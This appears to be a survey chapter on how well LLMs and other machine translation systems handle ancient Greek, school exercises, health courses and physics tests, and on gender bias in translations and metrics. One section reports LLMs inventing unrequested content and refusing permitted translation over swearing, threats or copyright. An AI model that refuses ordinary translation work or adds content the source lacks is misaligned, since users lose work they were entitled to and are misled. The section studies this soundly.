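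| | *On Mixtures* (already translated) | Drug recipes (never translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Passed on score alone | 97% | 63% |
| Passed with no critical error | 87% | 43% |

The stricter figures matter most to readers who don't know Greek, because they can't spot the one bad error in a translation, whereas a specialist could correct it and use the rest.

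#### Rarity or earlier translations

The models scored higher on *On Mixtures*, whose translations could have been in their training data, than on the recipe book, largely because of two of the ten recipe passages. On one, ChatGPT made 13 critical errors and scored 0, while Gemini scored 66. On the other, the best score was 54. Without these two passages, the recipe book's average rises to 91.4, less than four points below *On Mixtures*.

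The two passages were full of rare words. Zainaldin and colleagues measured the share of words in each passage that occur fewer than 50 times, or not at all, in a mostly literary collection of 10 million words of ancient Greek. The share was 41% and 43% in the two failed passages, and no more than 24% in any other passage in either book. Most of the critical errors involved terms for minerals, plants and the properties of drugs. Some of these terms puzzle specialists too, but others have a plain English equivalent, such as *elelisphakos* (sage).

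This comparison within the recipe book is the best evidence that rarity matters. None of the book's passages had a published English translation that the models could have memorized, yet the models translated most of them nearly as well as the familiar book. A good translation therefore does not require an earlier one.

The models may also have benefited from earlier published translations by picking up phrases from them. Overlap with the human translations, measured by BLEU, was about half as high for the recipe book as for *On Mixtures*, and leaving out the most difficult passages hardly changed this. But the researchers compared the output for *On Mixtures* with two human translations and the output for the recipes with only one, and a second reference gives a system more chances to match. The output was also far from a copy of either published version.

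Some of the gap in reliability also remains unexplained. Even without the three hardest recipe passages, only 62% of the translations passed and were free of critical errors, compared with 87% for *On Mixtures*. The cause could be moderately rare terms, the lack of earlier translations, or mistakes in the 1827 edition of the Greek text. Separating these explanations would require adding an untranslated theoretical work and a previously translated recipe book to the comparison.

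Rarity also depends on exposure, but to words rather than to a particular text. The legal results in Icelandic fit this. NLLB's training data could not have included the new acts, but their vocabulary could have appeared in it many times, in older acts. No such supply of similar documents exists for a pharmacist's recipe in Greek.

#### Predicting where a translation will fail

Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with the average score. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation weakens to −0.71, and with eight passages left, chance could produce one that strong about one time in twenty. The researchers suggest counting rare words to flag risky passages before anyone relies on a translation. This needs no reference translation or human judge, and it could work in any field with a large enough text collection. None of the passages had between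 24% and 41% rare words, so the study can't show where in that range translations start to fail.

The usual automatic scores would have been a poor guide to critical errors. A ChatGPT translation with 13 of them scored 73 on COMET, only slightly below ChatGPT's average of 75 for the whole recipe book.

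## Teaching and explanatory texts

School exercises seldom contain words as rare as the mineral names in Galen's drug recipes, but the reader has to follow an instruction or work out an answer. A small change in wording can therefore make the task impossible, or too easy to teach anything.

### How an exercise can fail in translation

Like sports terms, many terms in school exercises are also everyday words. In mathematics, "round" can mean to approximate a number rather than circular, and "property" means a characteristic rather than a possession. Exercises also contain many fragments without context, such as diagram labels, column headings and one-word answers. If "right" appears alone on a button, it may mean "correct" or the opposite of "left", and there is no way to determine which from the text.

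Textbooks also give separate definitions to words that people otherwise use as synonyms. In English physics lessons, speed is how fast something moves, while velocity also includes its direction. A car going round a bend at a steady speed therefore has a changing velocity. German normally uses *Geschwindigkeit* for both, so a literal translation would make the car's *Geschwindigkeit* both constant and changing. The translator has to add a word such as *Betrag* ("magnitude"), which has no counterpart in the English sentence.

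Exercises about language itself are harder still. In Czech, the letters *í* and *ý* sound the same, and pupils learn by heart which words take which. *Být* ("to be") and *bít* ("to hit") are pronounced identically. An exercise might ask pupils to fill in the missing letter in *Chci b_t doma* ("I want to be at home") and *Nesmíš b_t psa* ("You mustn't hit the dog"). The Ukrainian verbs, in Latin transcription, are *buty* and *byty*, which sound different. A system translating the exercise into Ukrainian could produce any of these versions:

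| Ukrainian version | What is left for the pupil to do |
|---|---|
| Complete sentences with *buty* and *byty* | nothing, because the answers are printed |
| The gap moved into the Ukrainian verbs, *b_ty* | choose *u* or *y* by ear |
| The Czech sentences kept, with the instruction and a gloss in Ukrainian | the original exercise |

The first version translates both sentences correctly but is useless as an exercise. The second no longer matches the instruction, and a Ukrainian speaker can solve it without knowing any Czech. The third suits a Ukrainian child at a Czech school, because the gloss shows which verb is meant but the child still has to know how to spell it. Someone teaching Ukrainian spelling would need a new exercise. The right choice depends on who the lesson is for, which may not be clear from the text. Automatic scores could easily favour the wrong version, because a metric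 that penalises untranslated source text would mark down the third.

### Czech school exercises at WMT

WMT's general task includes school exercises in its two language pairs from Czech, into Ukrainian and into German. The 2025 findings by Kocmi and colleagues describe 56 exercises, totalling 9,022 words, from Škola s nadhledem, an online portal for elementary schools. The exercises cover chemistry, geography, Czech and other subjects, and some segments are short phrases instead of sentences. Professional translators produced the reference translations for the EdUKate project. In 2024, WMT treated each page of an exercise as a separate document, but in 2025 it kept all the pages together, so systems had more context.

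The table gives human scores for school exercises, news and social texts. The last row averages the scores of all the machine translation systems judged, 18 for Ukrainian and 20 for German.

| System | Ukrainian, school | Ukrainian, news | Ukrainian, social | German, school | German, news | German, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 86.2 | 94.0 |
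| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 93.1 |
| Human | 93.0 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.7 | 94.7 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 92.4 |
| Algharb | 74.7 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 72.0 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Wenyiil | 72.9 | 93.6 | 89.6 | 72.3 | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| UvA-MT | 75.3 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 89.9 |
| Yolu | 66.4 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
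| Machine average | 84.3 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 |

The strongest general models had no particular trouble with the exercises. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both scored higher on exercises than on news in both languages, and exercises were Gemini's best type of text in Ukrainian. But 15 of the 18 systems tested in Ukrainian scored lower on exercises than on news. In German, half the systems did better on exercises and half on news, though all 20 did better on social texts than on exercises.

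The machine systems' scores ranged from 66.4 to 96.8 on the exercises, but only from 86.0 to 94.7 on Ukrainian news. A school that chose a system by its news score could have picked Algharb over Gemini and got much worse translations of the exercises.

In Ukrainian, Algharb, Wenyiil and Yolu each scored about 20 points lower on school exercises than on news. All three are built on the same version of Qwen 3, so their results aren't independent. The findings don't report what went wrong. Since people judged only about half of the test set, each exercise score probably comes from around 40 segments, and nine complete failures would be enough to lower it by 20 points.

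#### Model size and translation training

The organisers ran two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with the same generic instruction, which allows a closer comparison. On German news, the two scored almost the same, with 75.5 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 74.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model. On the exercises, the smaller model scored 69.0 and the larger one 85.4.

Two systems used the smaller version of Gemma. IRB-MT, which only adds prompts, scored 70.9 on the exercises, and the fine-tuned UvA-MT scored 69.0. Fine-tuning had apparently raised the score on dialogues from 76.2 to 94.6 but did not help with the exercises, even though UvA-MT had been trained on GPT-4o-mini's translations of the test texts themselves. The larger Gemma may have more knowledge of school subjects or be better at keeping the parts of an exercise in order, but the scores can't show which.

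#### Limits of the comparison

The comparison with news and social texts favours the exercises. The organisers selected difficult news and social texts, but had too few exercises to do the same with them. They also dropped exercises with fewer than 90 words, which probably had the least context. The Czech social texts were also unusual, because most were messages between Czech and Ukrainian speakers, collected with consent from users of a translation service.

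The judging was also limited. One person scored all the German translations, so the differences between types of text partly reflect how strict that person was with each type. The seven Ukrainian judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with one another. Comparisons between systems on the same exercises are more reliable, because the texts and judges were the same for every system.

ESA also doesn't require judges to try the exercise. A judge could reasonably give a high score to the version of the Czech spelling exercise that includes the answers, because both of its sentences are correct. The high scores for Gemini and GPT-4.1 therefore show that their translations read well and keep the meaning, but not that a pupil could use them.

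#### The EdUKate systems

In 2025, Charles University in Prague entered CUNI-EdUKate-v1, a system named after the project. The team fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM on translations, then trained it to prefer better translations over worse ones. The system doesn't appear in the human rankings, so it has no human score for exercises. Another of the university's systems, CUNI-MH-v2, is based on the same model and scored 73.0 on exercises and 73.8 on news in German. Its exercise score was about 20 points below Gemini's.

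The university entered both lines of systems again in 2026, according to Machine Translate. It is unclear whether they had to translate school texts, because WMT's plan for that year listed news, social and spoken texts, with a fourth type to be announced.

### Health courses in low-resource languages

For teaching material in smaller languages, which have less text than Czech, German or Ukrainian, the best evidence comes from the World Health Organization's former e-learning platform, which offered courses to health workers and the public from 2017 to 2024. For *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) collected 2,978 documents from the platform, with 26,824 sentences in English and more than 20 other languages. Experts wrote the courses, and professionals translated them.

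The courses were behind a login page, which should have kept them out of most training data. Merx and colleagues checked this by searching two large web collections and Google for sentences from the courses, and found only the public course descriptions.

For their experiments, they used a single course on hand hygiene that exists in nine low-resource languages: Albanian, Armenian, Azerbaijani, Georgian, Kazakh, Macedonian, Sinhala, Somali and Tetun. They compared three LLMs with encoder-decoder systems, including the largest NLLB model, which has 54 billion parameters. NLLB received one sentence at a time, as in its training. The LLMs were tested in five ways:

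1. Translating each sentence alone.
2. Translating it with the sentence before and the sentence after as context.
3. Translating it with the whole document as context.
4. Translating the whole document at once.
5. Translating the whole document and then correcting the result.

The table shows chrF++ scores for the course, and for fiction and news in five other low-resource languages. The last three columns show how many points each LLM gained by translating whole documents instead of single sentences.

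| Text | NLLB 54B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gain, Gemini | Gain, DeepSeek-V3 | Gain, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health course | 50.5 | 55.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Fiction | 43.0 | 50.7 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| News | 53.6 | 54.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Gemini beat NLLB in every language that both support (NLLB doesn't cover Tetun). Most of its lead came from having the whole document as input. When both models translated single sentences, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma scored below NLLB on the health course, so NLLB was still the best open model for it in 2025. In French, Russian and Spanish, all four models did about equally well.

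Context may improve the translation of a course, because a course often introduces a term once and then relies on it. If one page defines "hand rub" and a later one says "apply the rub", a system given only the later sentence lacks the definition of "the rub". Merx and colleagues suggest that health texts need this kind of coherence more than news does, since news often consists of self-contained sentences.

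The evidence for the gain is mixed. Translating whole health documents did not improve Gemini's scores on MetricX, a learned metric. This may be because MetricX scored each sentence separately, so using a term consistently couldn't raise the score, whereas matching the reference's term could raise chrF++. Or the wording may have moved closer to the reference without getting better. Nobody scored the translations by hand, and Merx and colleagues note that MetricX is untested in low-resource languages.

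Another LLM, Kimi K2, labeled the errors. It found fewer mistranslations and wrong terms in Gemini's output than in NLLB's, but more omissions and more passages that were more specific than the source. An omitted step in a hygiene course matters more than an awkward phrase, and readers are less likely to notice it.

The study doesn't show that health courses are harder to translate than news. The news texts were in different languages, so their chrF++ scores aren't comparable. One course on hand washing is also weak evidence about courses on Ebola or vaccination, which have more specialised vocabulary.

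### A physics test in 53 languages

The Force Concept Inventory is a 30-question multiple-choice test that physics teachers use to check whether students understand Newton's laws. Each wrong answer is written to attract students with a particular misconception, so the wording has to be precise. PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, offers 33 translations. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate the test into 53 languages and then back into English.

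Outright failures were rare. Of the 1,590 translated questions, two were incomplete and one was a nonsensical mixture of Malayalam and English. The translations back into English were worse, with content missing from 30 questions in 20 languages.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to solve the test in each language. It answered 75% of the translated questions correctly, 76% of those translated back, and 77% of the English originals. Most of its mistakes were on the 11 questions that depend on a picture, which it often got wrong in English too. It answered the 10 questions without pictures correctly 98% of the time in translation and every time in English.

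These figures suggest that nearly all the translated questions can still be solved, but this is a lenient test of translation quality. Physicists and native speakers who read some of the translations found mistranslations and scientific terms without an exact equivalent. Some of these errors changed the physics. GPT-4o still answered almost all the questions correctly, perhaps because it could work out what a badly translated sentence meant by using knowledge of physics that students are still learning.

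GPT-4o's training data may also have included the test. Babayeva and colleagues think the model's trouble with answer labels shows that it wasn't simply reproducing memorized answers. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out prior exposure to the test, because a model can misread a label even when the question was in its training data.

People often check a text in a language they can't read by translating it back into English, but this can hide faults in the text. GPT-4o answered one question wrong in about seven of the 53 languages, but answered it correctly every time after translating it back into English. Either the back-translation corrected a fault in the translated question, or the model reasons less well in those languages. In the first case, someone checking only the English would have missed the fault.

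#### Answer labels

The answer labels caused a problem unrelated to physics. In languages with non-Latin scripts, GPT-4o sometimes replaced the letters A to E with local ones. In Bulgarian, it did this in only two questions, but then gave all 30 answers in Cyrillic letters. The Bulgarian alphabet begins А, Б, В, Г, Д, and its third letter looks like the Latin B. If the options have Latin labels and the answer is a Cyrillic В, a marker can't tell whether it means the second option or the third. A teacher could avoid this by numbering the options.

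#### Translated tests as a measure of translation

Developers often machine-translate English tests to measure how well an LLM works in other languages. A lower score in Hindi may come from the model's weaker Hindi, errors in the translation, or a faulty English question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, aims to measure how much of the drop in accuracy comes from translation errors and how much from flaws in the original questions. The physics study partly controlled for this because it also tested GPT-4o in English.

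### Whether teaching texts are harder than others

Only WMT scored teaching texts alongside other texts from the same language, using the same systems and judges. Its scores are fairly good evidence that school exercises are harder for some smaller models, since the same systems did badly in both target languages. They give no evidence that the exercises are harder for the best models of 2025. Explanatory prose doesn't seem to be difficult in itself, since LLMs in the study of Galen translated his theoretical treatise better than his drug recipes.

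None of these studies gave the translated exercises to pupils, so they don't show whether the exercises still work. A teacher could easily test this by giving the original to one class and the translation to another, then checking which questions became much harder or easier. For exercises about language, reading the translation would often be enough, because a reader would quickly notice if it gave away the answer.

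### Explanations that nobody asked for

An encoder-decoder system produces a translation and nothing else, though the translation may be nonsense. An LLM can also talk about the translation, decline to do it, or improve on the author. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, call all output that goes beyond the source overgeneration. Both work for Language Weaver, a commercial translation service. They distinguish three kinds by content:

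| Kind | What the LLM adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | comments on its own work | "Translation into Italian:" before the text |
| Confabulation | invented content | a country that the source doesn't name |
| Useful clarification | help that a human translator might give | an abbreviation written out in full |

In one of their examples, an English sentence describes the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation says the programme is North Korea's. The LLM may have guessed correctly, but if the article was about another country, the translation makes a false accusation. The Dutch sentence reads well, so a reader has no reason to suspect that anything was added.

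A useful clarification in one text can be a mistake in another. Writing out "WHO" as "World Health Organization" helps someone reading a news report but gives away the answer in an exercise that asks what WHO stands for. Similarly, an LLM that explains a difficult word in a reading test undermines the test, even if the explanation is correct.

LLMs seem prone to adding comments when they translate short fragments. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one LLM replied that a numerical fraction needs no translation, then offered a Japanese version anyway. The text came from WMT's 2024 test, which included social media posts, so "1/3" may have labelled the first of three linked posts, in which case the explanation was also wrong. School exercises contain many such fragments, so LLMs may be especially likely to add comments when translating them, but nobody seems to have counted how often this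 happens.

#### How often it happens

The available figures can't be used to estimate how often translations contain added text in general. Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations in 4,901 WMT translations into Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but they had selected translations with either perfect scores or scores of 10 or less. In another set, 22 of 197 Italian translations contained small additions, but professional translators had commented on all 197, so these translations probably had more problems than usual.

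In the physics study, GPT-4o had instructions to return only the translated text. It added phrases such as "Official translation:" to only two questions when translating back into English. Users who leave out this instruction will probably see more such comments.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's worst translation failures were mostly text in the wrong language, overgeneration and failed attempts to translate. Dedicated translation systems failed in other ways, such as repeating a word endlessly. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) finds that leading LLMs no longer invent content on the older tests for it, but often do on a new test designed for LLMs. Passing an older test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't invent content.

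Invented content is a much bigger problem in low-resource languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines translations into English from languages such as Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Some outputs were unrelated to the source, some stayed on topic but said something different, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Medical conversations were especially affected, and in many cases the whole set was invented. Some of the invented text contained racist or violent content or medical misinformation. The error analysis was preliminary and covered only some of the languages.

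#### Refusals

Vasileva and Sim also count refusals as overgeneration, because the user gets an explanation in place of a translation. The LLMs they studied gave three reasons for refusing: vulgar language, threats and copyright. In one case, someone had sworn about a file that wouldn't open, and the LLM offered to translate a more polite version.

A user who reads the output will notice a refusal immediately, so it does less harm than an invented phrase. A refusal is more serious when a program translates thousands of segments and publishes them unread. Teaching material could plausibly be refused for all three reasons, since history lessons quote threats, and literature lessons quote swear words and copyrighted poems.

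#### Detecting additions

Language Weaver's own quality estimation model had rated some translations as good that human annotators rated only as adequate. The additions were fluent, so they didn't look like errors. Vasileva and Sim therefore trained the model further on artificial examples of overgeneration, and also tried a method based on word alignment:

1. A program called an aligner links each word of the translation to the source word that it translates.
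2. A second program goes through the translation and looks for words without a link.
3. If it finds two or three such words in a row, it flags them as an addition.

The method can't catch a single added word, because flagging every unlinked word would produce too many false alarms. Even a correct translation contains words without a direct counterpart. In the Dutch example, the addition is only two words, *van Noord-Korea*, so a threshold of three could miss it. The aligner might also link these words to "its", in which case no threshold would catch them. The method also can't distinguish an invention from a useful clarification, since neither has a counterpart in the source, so a person would still have to check what it flags.

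Vasileva has since built the 2026 WMT test suite on refusals, which also covers overgeneration and invented content. It should allow direct comparison of how often each system refuses or adds content. The programme published by Machine Translate also lists a benchmark for extracting the clean translation from an LLM's output and a study of whether quality metrics penalise additions and omissions equally.

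## Gender bias in word choice

The grammar of the target language sometimes forces a translation to add information that the source leaves out. The English sentence "I was surprised" doesn't reveal the writer's gender, but Russian past-tense verbs and participles agree with it. A man writes *ya byl udivlyon* and a woman writes *ya byla udivlena*. The same is true in Serbian, where a man writes *bio sam iznenađen* and a woman writes *bila sam iznenađena*. Translation from Turkish into English has a similar problem because the Turkish pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it", so *O bir doktor* can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". Turkish speakers often leave the pronoun out, and *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation* (Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal, 2024) used such sentences to test Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini.

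A human translator who doesn't know a person's gender can look elsewhere in the text or ask the author. A translation system usually has only the text it receives, and its choice reflects which words went with which gender in its training data. Its output can be far more one-sided than that data. For example, if men wrote 60% of the Russian headphone reviews in the data, a system that always picks the likelier form would use masculine forms for the reviewer in every headphone review.

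Gender can affect a translation in its grammar, in its nouns for people and in its other vocabulary:

| What the system chooses | Source | Possible translations |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | English "I was surprised" | Russian *ya byl udivlyon* (man), *ya byla udivlena* (woman) |
| Noun for an occupation | English "the teacher" | Russian *uchitel* (masculine), *uchitelnitsa* (feminine) |
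| Descriptive word | Finnish *hyvännäköinen*, "good-looking" | English "handsome", "pretty" |

A noun's grammatical gender doesn't always match the gender of the person it refers to. The Russian word *vrach* (doctor) is masculine but is normally used for women too, so counting masculine nouns may suggest bias where a Russian reader sees none.

For *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi and colleagues had about 90 people correct the gender in machine translations. Correcting a translation to refer to women took significantly more time and more edits than correcting one to refer to men. Existing automatic measures of bias did not reflect this difference.

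### The writer's gender in product reviews

WMT's 2025 suite on gender, GENDER1PERSON, tests how systems translate a writer's statements about themselves from English into Russian and Serbian. Its creators, Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, chose 1,000 Amazon reviews, spread evenly over ten product categories. They gave each system a gender score, which runs from −100, if every translated review has a feminine writer, to 100, if every one has a masculine writer:

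gender score = percentage of masculine reviews − percentage of feminine reviews

A system that writes 550 reviews as a man and 450 as a woman scores 55 − 45 = 10.

Most systems preferred the masculine in both languages, and none preferred the feminine overall. In each language, seven systems scored between −10 and 10, the study's range for balanced systems. That range is reasonable for 1,000 reviews, because a system choosing a gender at random for each one would score within about 6 points of 0 in 95% of cases.

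A balanced total can still hide strong biases. In this invented example, two systems each translate 100 reviews of power drills and 100 of face cream:

| | System A, masculine / feminine | System A, score | System B, masculine / feminine | System B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power drills | 90 / 10 | 80 | 52 / 48 | 4 |
| Face cream | 10 / 90 | −80 | 48 / 52 | −4 |
| Both | 100 / 100 | 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 |

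Both systems score 0 overall, although System A nearly always assumes that men buy drills and women buy face cream. In the real results, Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski also found that the writer's gender depended largely on the product, and that even the systems with balanced totals were biased in different ways for different categories.

A better summary would average the absolute values of the category scores, which gives 80 for System A and 4 for System B. With only 100 reviews per category, a system that chose at random would score about 8, so a small value is not evidence of bias.

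#### Forms that include both genders

In their 2025 English-to-Russian test suite, Manakhimova and colleagues noticed that systems had, for the first time, consistently produced forms that include both genders instead of only one. For "bought", a system might write *kupil(a)*, which combines the masculine *kupil* and the feminine *kupila*. Other examples were *mog(la)* ("could") and *gotov(a)* ("ready"). They found such forms in the output of 33 of the 42 systems and in several categories of the suite.

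This result is compatible with the masculine majority in GENDER1PERSON, which tested the same year's systems, partly in the same language. A system can use an inclusive form in some sentences and the masculine in most others. The texts also differ. Manakhimova and colleagues used mostly single sentences, in which one bracket is easy to read. A product review may contain ten verbs and adjectives about the writer, and a bracket in each would make the review look like an official form. Reviews also name a product, which a system may associate with one gender.

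*Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?* (2025) tests whether LLMs can avoid gendered forms altogether in Amazon reviews, and reports that a special instruction reduced the bias but also caused a number of errors. The errors may arise because some sentences are harder to make neutral than others. "I was surprised" has a natural neutral translation in Russian, *menya eto udivilo* ("this surprised me"), because the verb now agrees with "this", but "I bought this kettle" has no equally simple solution. A system could write that the writer has the kettle, but that would leave out the purchase.

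### Occupations

Many tests of occupational bias use sentences in which the context shows the person's gender. In "The plumber apologised to the baker because she had arrived late", the natural reading is that the plumber is a woman, so translating "plumber" as a man is an error. This makes such sentences easier to score than ambiguous ones. WinoMT, a widely used collection of them, pairs occupations with pronouns that either fit or contradict a stereotype.

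*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) applies this approach to LLMs. Llama 2, a general model from 2023, chose the right gender for 80.8% of the men but only 23.3% of the women, and for 48.9% of all cases. The paper supplements this accuracy with two measures that separate a model's use of evidence from its habits:

- Minimal pair accuracy uses two sentences that differ only in the pronoun, "he" or "she". The model passes if it gets both right. A model that always writes the masculine would get half the individual sentences right but pass no pairs.
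- Prior Bias uses sentences with no clue to the person's gender and reports the shares of masculine and feminine translations. No answer counts as wrong.

Llama 2 and TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, both chose the masculine in about 85% of the sentences that gave no clue to gender. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions, did better on the pairs and wrote about 25% of the occupations in the feminine. Even so, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* concludes that LLMs do not generally do better than encoder-decoder systems on measures of gender.

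*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026) suggests that the masculine default does not always improve. It compares two general models with versions tuned for translation. Tuning improved minimal-pair accuracy in every target language, but the masculine default persisted in all the model families and languages. So translation training can make a model better at using a pronoun such as "she" without changing the gender it chooses when there is no pronoun.

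Before tuning, the models passed pairs mainly for occupations in which women are the majority. This fits a general masculine default. A model's stereotype of nurses as women works against that default, but its stereotype of plumbers as men reinforces it, so a single "she" has to outweigh both.

Older encoder-decoder systems have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) tested OPUS-MT and mBART on sentences about occupations. Both models had particular trouble with sentences about women in jobs that people associate with men. Adding a tag that states the person's gender gave mixed results because the models then used the masculine too often.

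#### From a language without gender

When a system translates into English from a language without gendered pronouns, its choices of "he" and "she" can be counted to measure its assumptions about gender. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about occupations into English. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women. The translations were closer to which jobs surveyed Hungarians considered men's or women's than to the actual numbers of men and women in those jobs, probably because the system learned from writing that follows stereotypes about jobs.

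Google Translate has changed since 2020, but later tests still find a masculine preference. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested GPT-4, Google Translate and two encoder-decoder models on 3,950 difficult scenarios they wrote in six languages, including Persian, Indonesian and Finnish. All four systems struggled with genderless text. In passages about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. Fine-tuning mBART-50, a much smaller model, on the researchers' own examples removed most of the bias. This shows that the bias is not inherent to translation systems, though the improvement on similar examples may not carry over to real news stories or letters.

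In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez adapted WinoMT to Basque, which also has no grammatical gender. They had LLMs and other systems translate Basque occupations into Spanish and French, and found that the translations systematically favoured masculine forms. They also compared their results with official employment data. This matters because most such tests rely on US lists of "male" and "female" jobs, which may not fit the Basque Country.

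For 2026, Machine Translate lists a WMT test suite by Yusuf Öztop on occupational gender bias and male default in Turkish-to-English translation. A test has to distinguish these two biases. A system that makes every engineer "he" and every nurse "she" has an occupational bias, while one that makes both "he" has a male default. Counting masculine pronouns for each occupation, rather than in total, would distinguish them. WMT made such suites easier to submit in 2026 by accepting language pairs outside the general task, whose source languages in 2025 were English, Czech and Japanese.

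### Adjectives, dialogue and other context

An adjective can affect which gender a system chooses, or its own form can depend on that choice. Farkas and Németh tested the first effect by adding adjectives to their Hungarian sentences. The adjectives changed some pronouns in the translations, but the occupation had a greater effect.

*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tested occupations and adjectives in gender-ambiguous English sentences, which LLMs and other systems translated into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. The systems still defaulted to the masculine, with exceptions mainly in Dutch. The Dutch result may be partly due to the language itself, because Dutch adjectives have the same endings for men and women and many Dutch occupational nouns are now used for both. Prompting for alternatives produced more varied and more neutral translations in all four languages.

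WMT already had two test suites on these questions in 2024. One used short scenes in which characters talk to each other. In "'You are so stubborn,' Anna told her brother", the adjective describes the brother, so a Spanish translation needs *terco*, not *terca*. Other scenes left the gender open. The suite varied the descriptions of the characters and the adverbs for how they spoke, neither of which should matter when the gender is clear. Stereotypes in the descriptions and in the adverbs both significantly affected the gender of the adjectives in the dialogue. A longer passage can therefore mislead a system as well as help it, since it contains more stereotypes as well as more real evidence of gender.

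The other suite, Friðriksdóttir's GenderQueer, tested 17 systems on translation from English into Icelandic. Most did fairly well with the vocabulary for sexual and gender minorities but much worse with the grammar. Accuracy was low for adjective endings, some models had particular trouble with the feminine, and singular "they" caused widespread problems. Icelandic has a newer pronoun for people who are neither men nor women, *hán*, which takes neuter adjectives, so a system that uses *hán* with masculine adjectives gets the agreement wrong. The systems tested date from 2024, and the leading models have improved greatly in Icelandic since then.

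#### Vocabulary that changes with gender

There is much less evidence on whether systems describe men and women in different words. To test this, researchers could translate the same Finnish passage twice, once about Matti and once about Maria, and compare the adjectives, verbs and nouns. If the same Finnish word becomes "determined" for Matti and "stubborn" for Maria, the system has changed the description. Some differences would be correct, so the test would need a list of exceptions. Russian, for example, normally uses *zhenilsya* for a man who got married and *vyshla zamuzh* for a woman.

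None of the six WMT 2025 test suites measures gender bias in word choice. The closest result is from Murillo and colleagues, who had systems translate sentences about men and women into Basque. Some models got slightly higher quality scores on the sentences about men. The scores don't show whether the difference came from word choice, grammar or omissions, and Basque has no gendered endings that could explain it.

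Gender agreement is much easier to check automatically than word choice. A program can find *kupil* and *kupila* in a text, but a reader has to decide whether "stubborn" was a fair translation. Because there is a lack of tests for word choice, a system could do well on every current gender test and still describe women less favourably.

### Gender bias in the metrics

Developers use automatic scores to choose systems, training data and individual translations, so a bias in the scores can spread to all of these. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), part of WMT's 2025 evaluation of metrics, tests for gender bias in scores for translations from three languages into 11 languages with grammatical gender. Each source text mentions a person's occupation but not their gender, and comes with two translations, one masculine and one feminine. For "The lawyer closed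 the file", the German versions would be *Der Anwalt schloss die Akte* and *Die Anwältin schloss die Akte*. The source supports both equally, so a quality estimation model should give them about the same score. *GAMBIT+* found a "clear overall tendency to favor masculine forms".

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio et al., 2025) found the same preference with other datasets, and that quality estimation models gave neutral translations lower scores. When the context showed the person's gender, the models picked the wrong form more often for women than for men.

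A metric that scores masculine translations too high can pass that bias to any system developers tune on it, just as a metric that favors Standard Arabic over Egyptian can. Even a small bias matters when a system generates many translations and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose a metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and it scores masculine translations 2 points too high. With one masculine and one feminine candidate of equal quality, the masculine one is chosen about 61% of the time. With 50 of each, a masculine one is chosen about 75% of the time, because the best score usually comes from the upper tail of the distribution, where a small advantage has a larger effect on the odds. The metric would then score this system above an equally good one that chose masculine and feminine translations equally often.

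Metrics that compare a translation with a single reference penalize every system whose guess about gender differs from the human translator's. If the translator wrote a review as a man, the reference contains *kupil*, and a system that writes *kupila* loses points even though the English allows either gender.

#### The Icelandic objection

A test of metrics also needs two equally good translations. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that much of the Icelandic in GAMBIT+ fails this requirement. For a writer, the feminine version uses *rithöfundarkonunnar*, a word that does not exist. For a theatre prompter, the words in both versions are invented. For a nuclear power plant operator, both versions use the same invented word, and the feminine one just adds "(fem.)".

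The paper also objects to the design of GAMBIT+. Many Icelandic occupational nouns are masculine but correct for anyone, so a woman can be a *rithöfundur* ("writer"). A metric is right to prefer this word to an invented feminine one, but GAMBIT+ would count that preference as bias. A native speaker would probably have noticed the invented words quickly.

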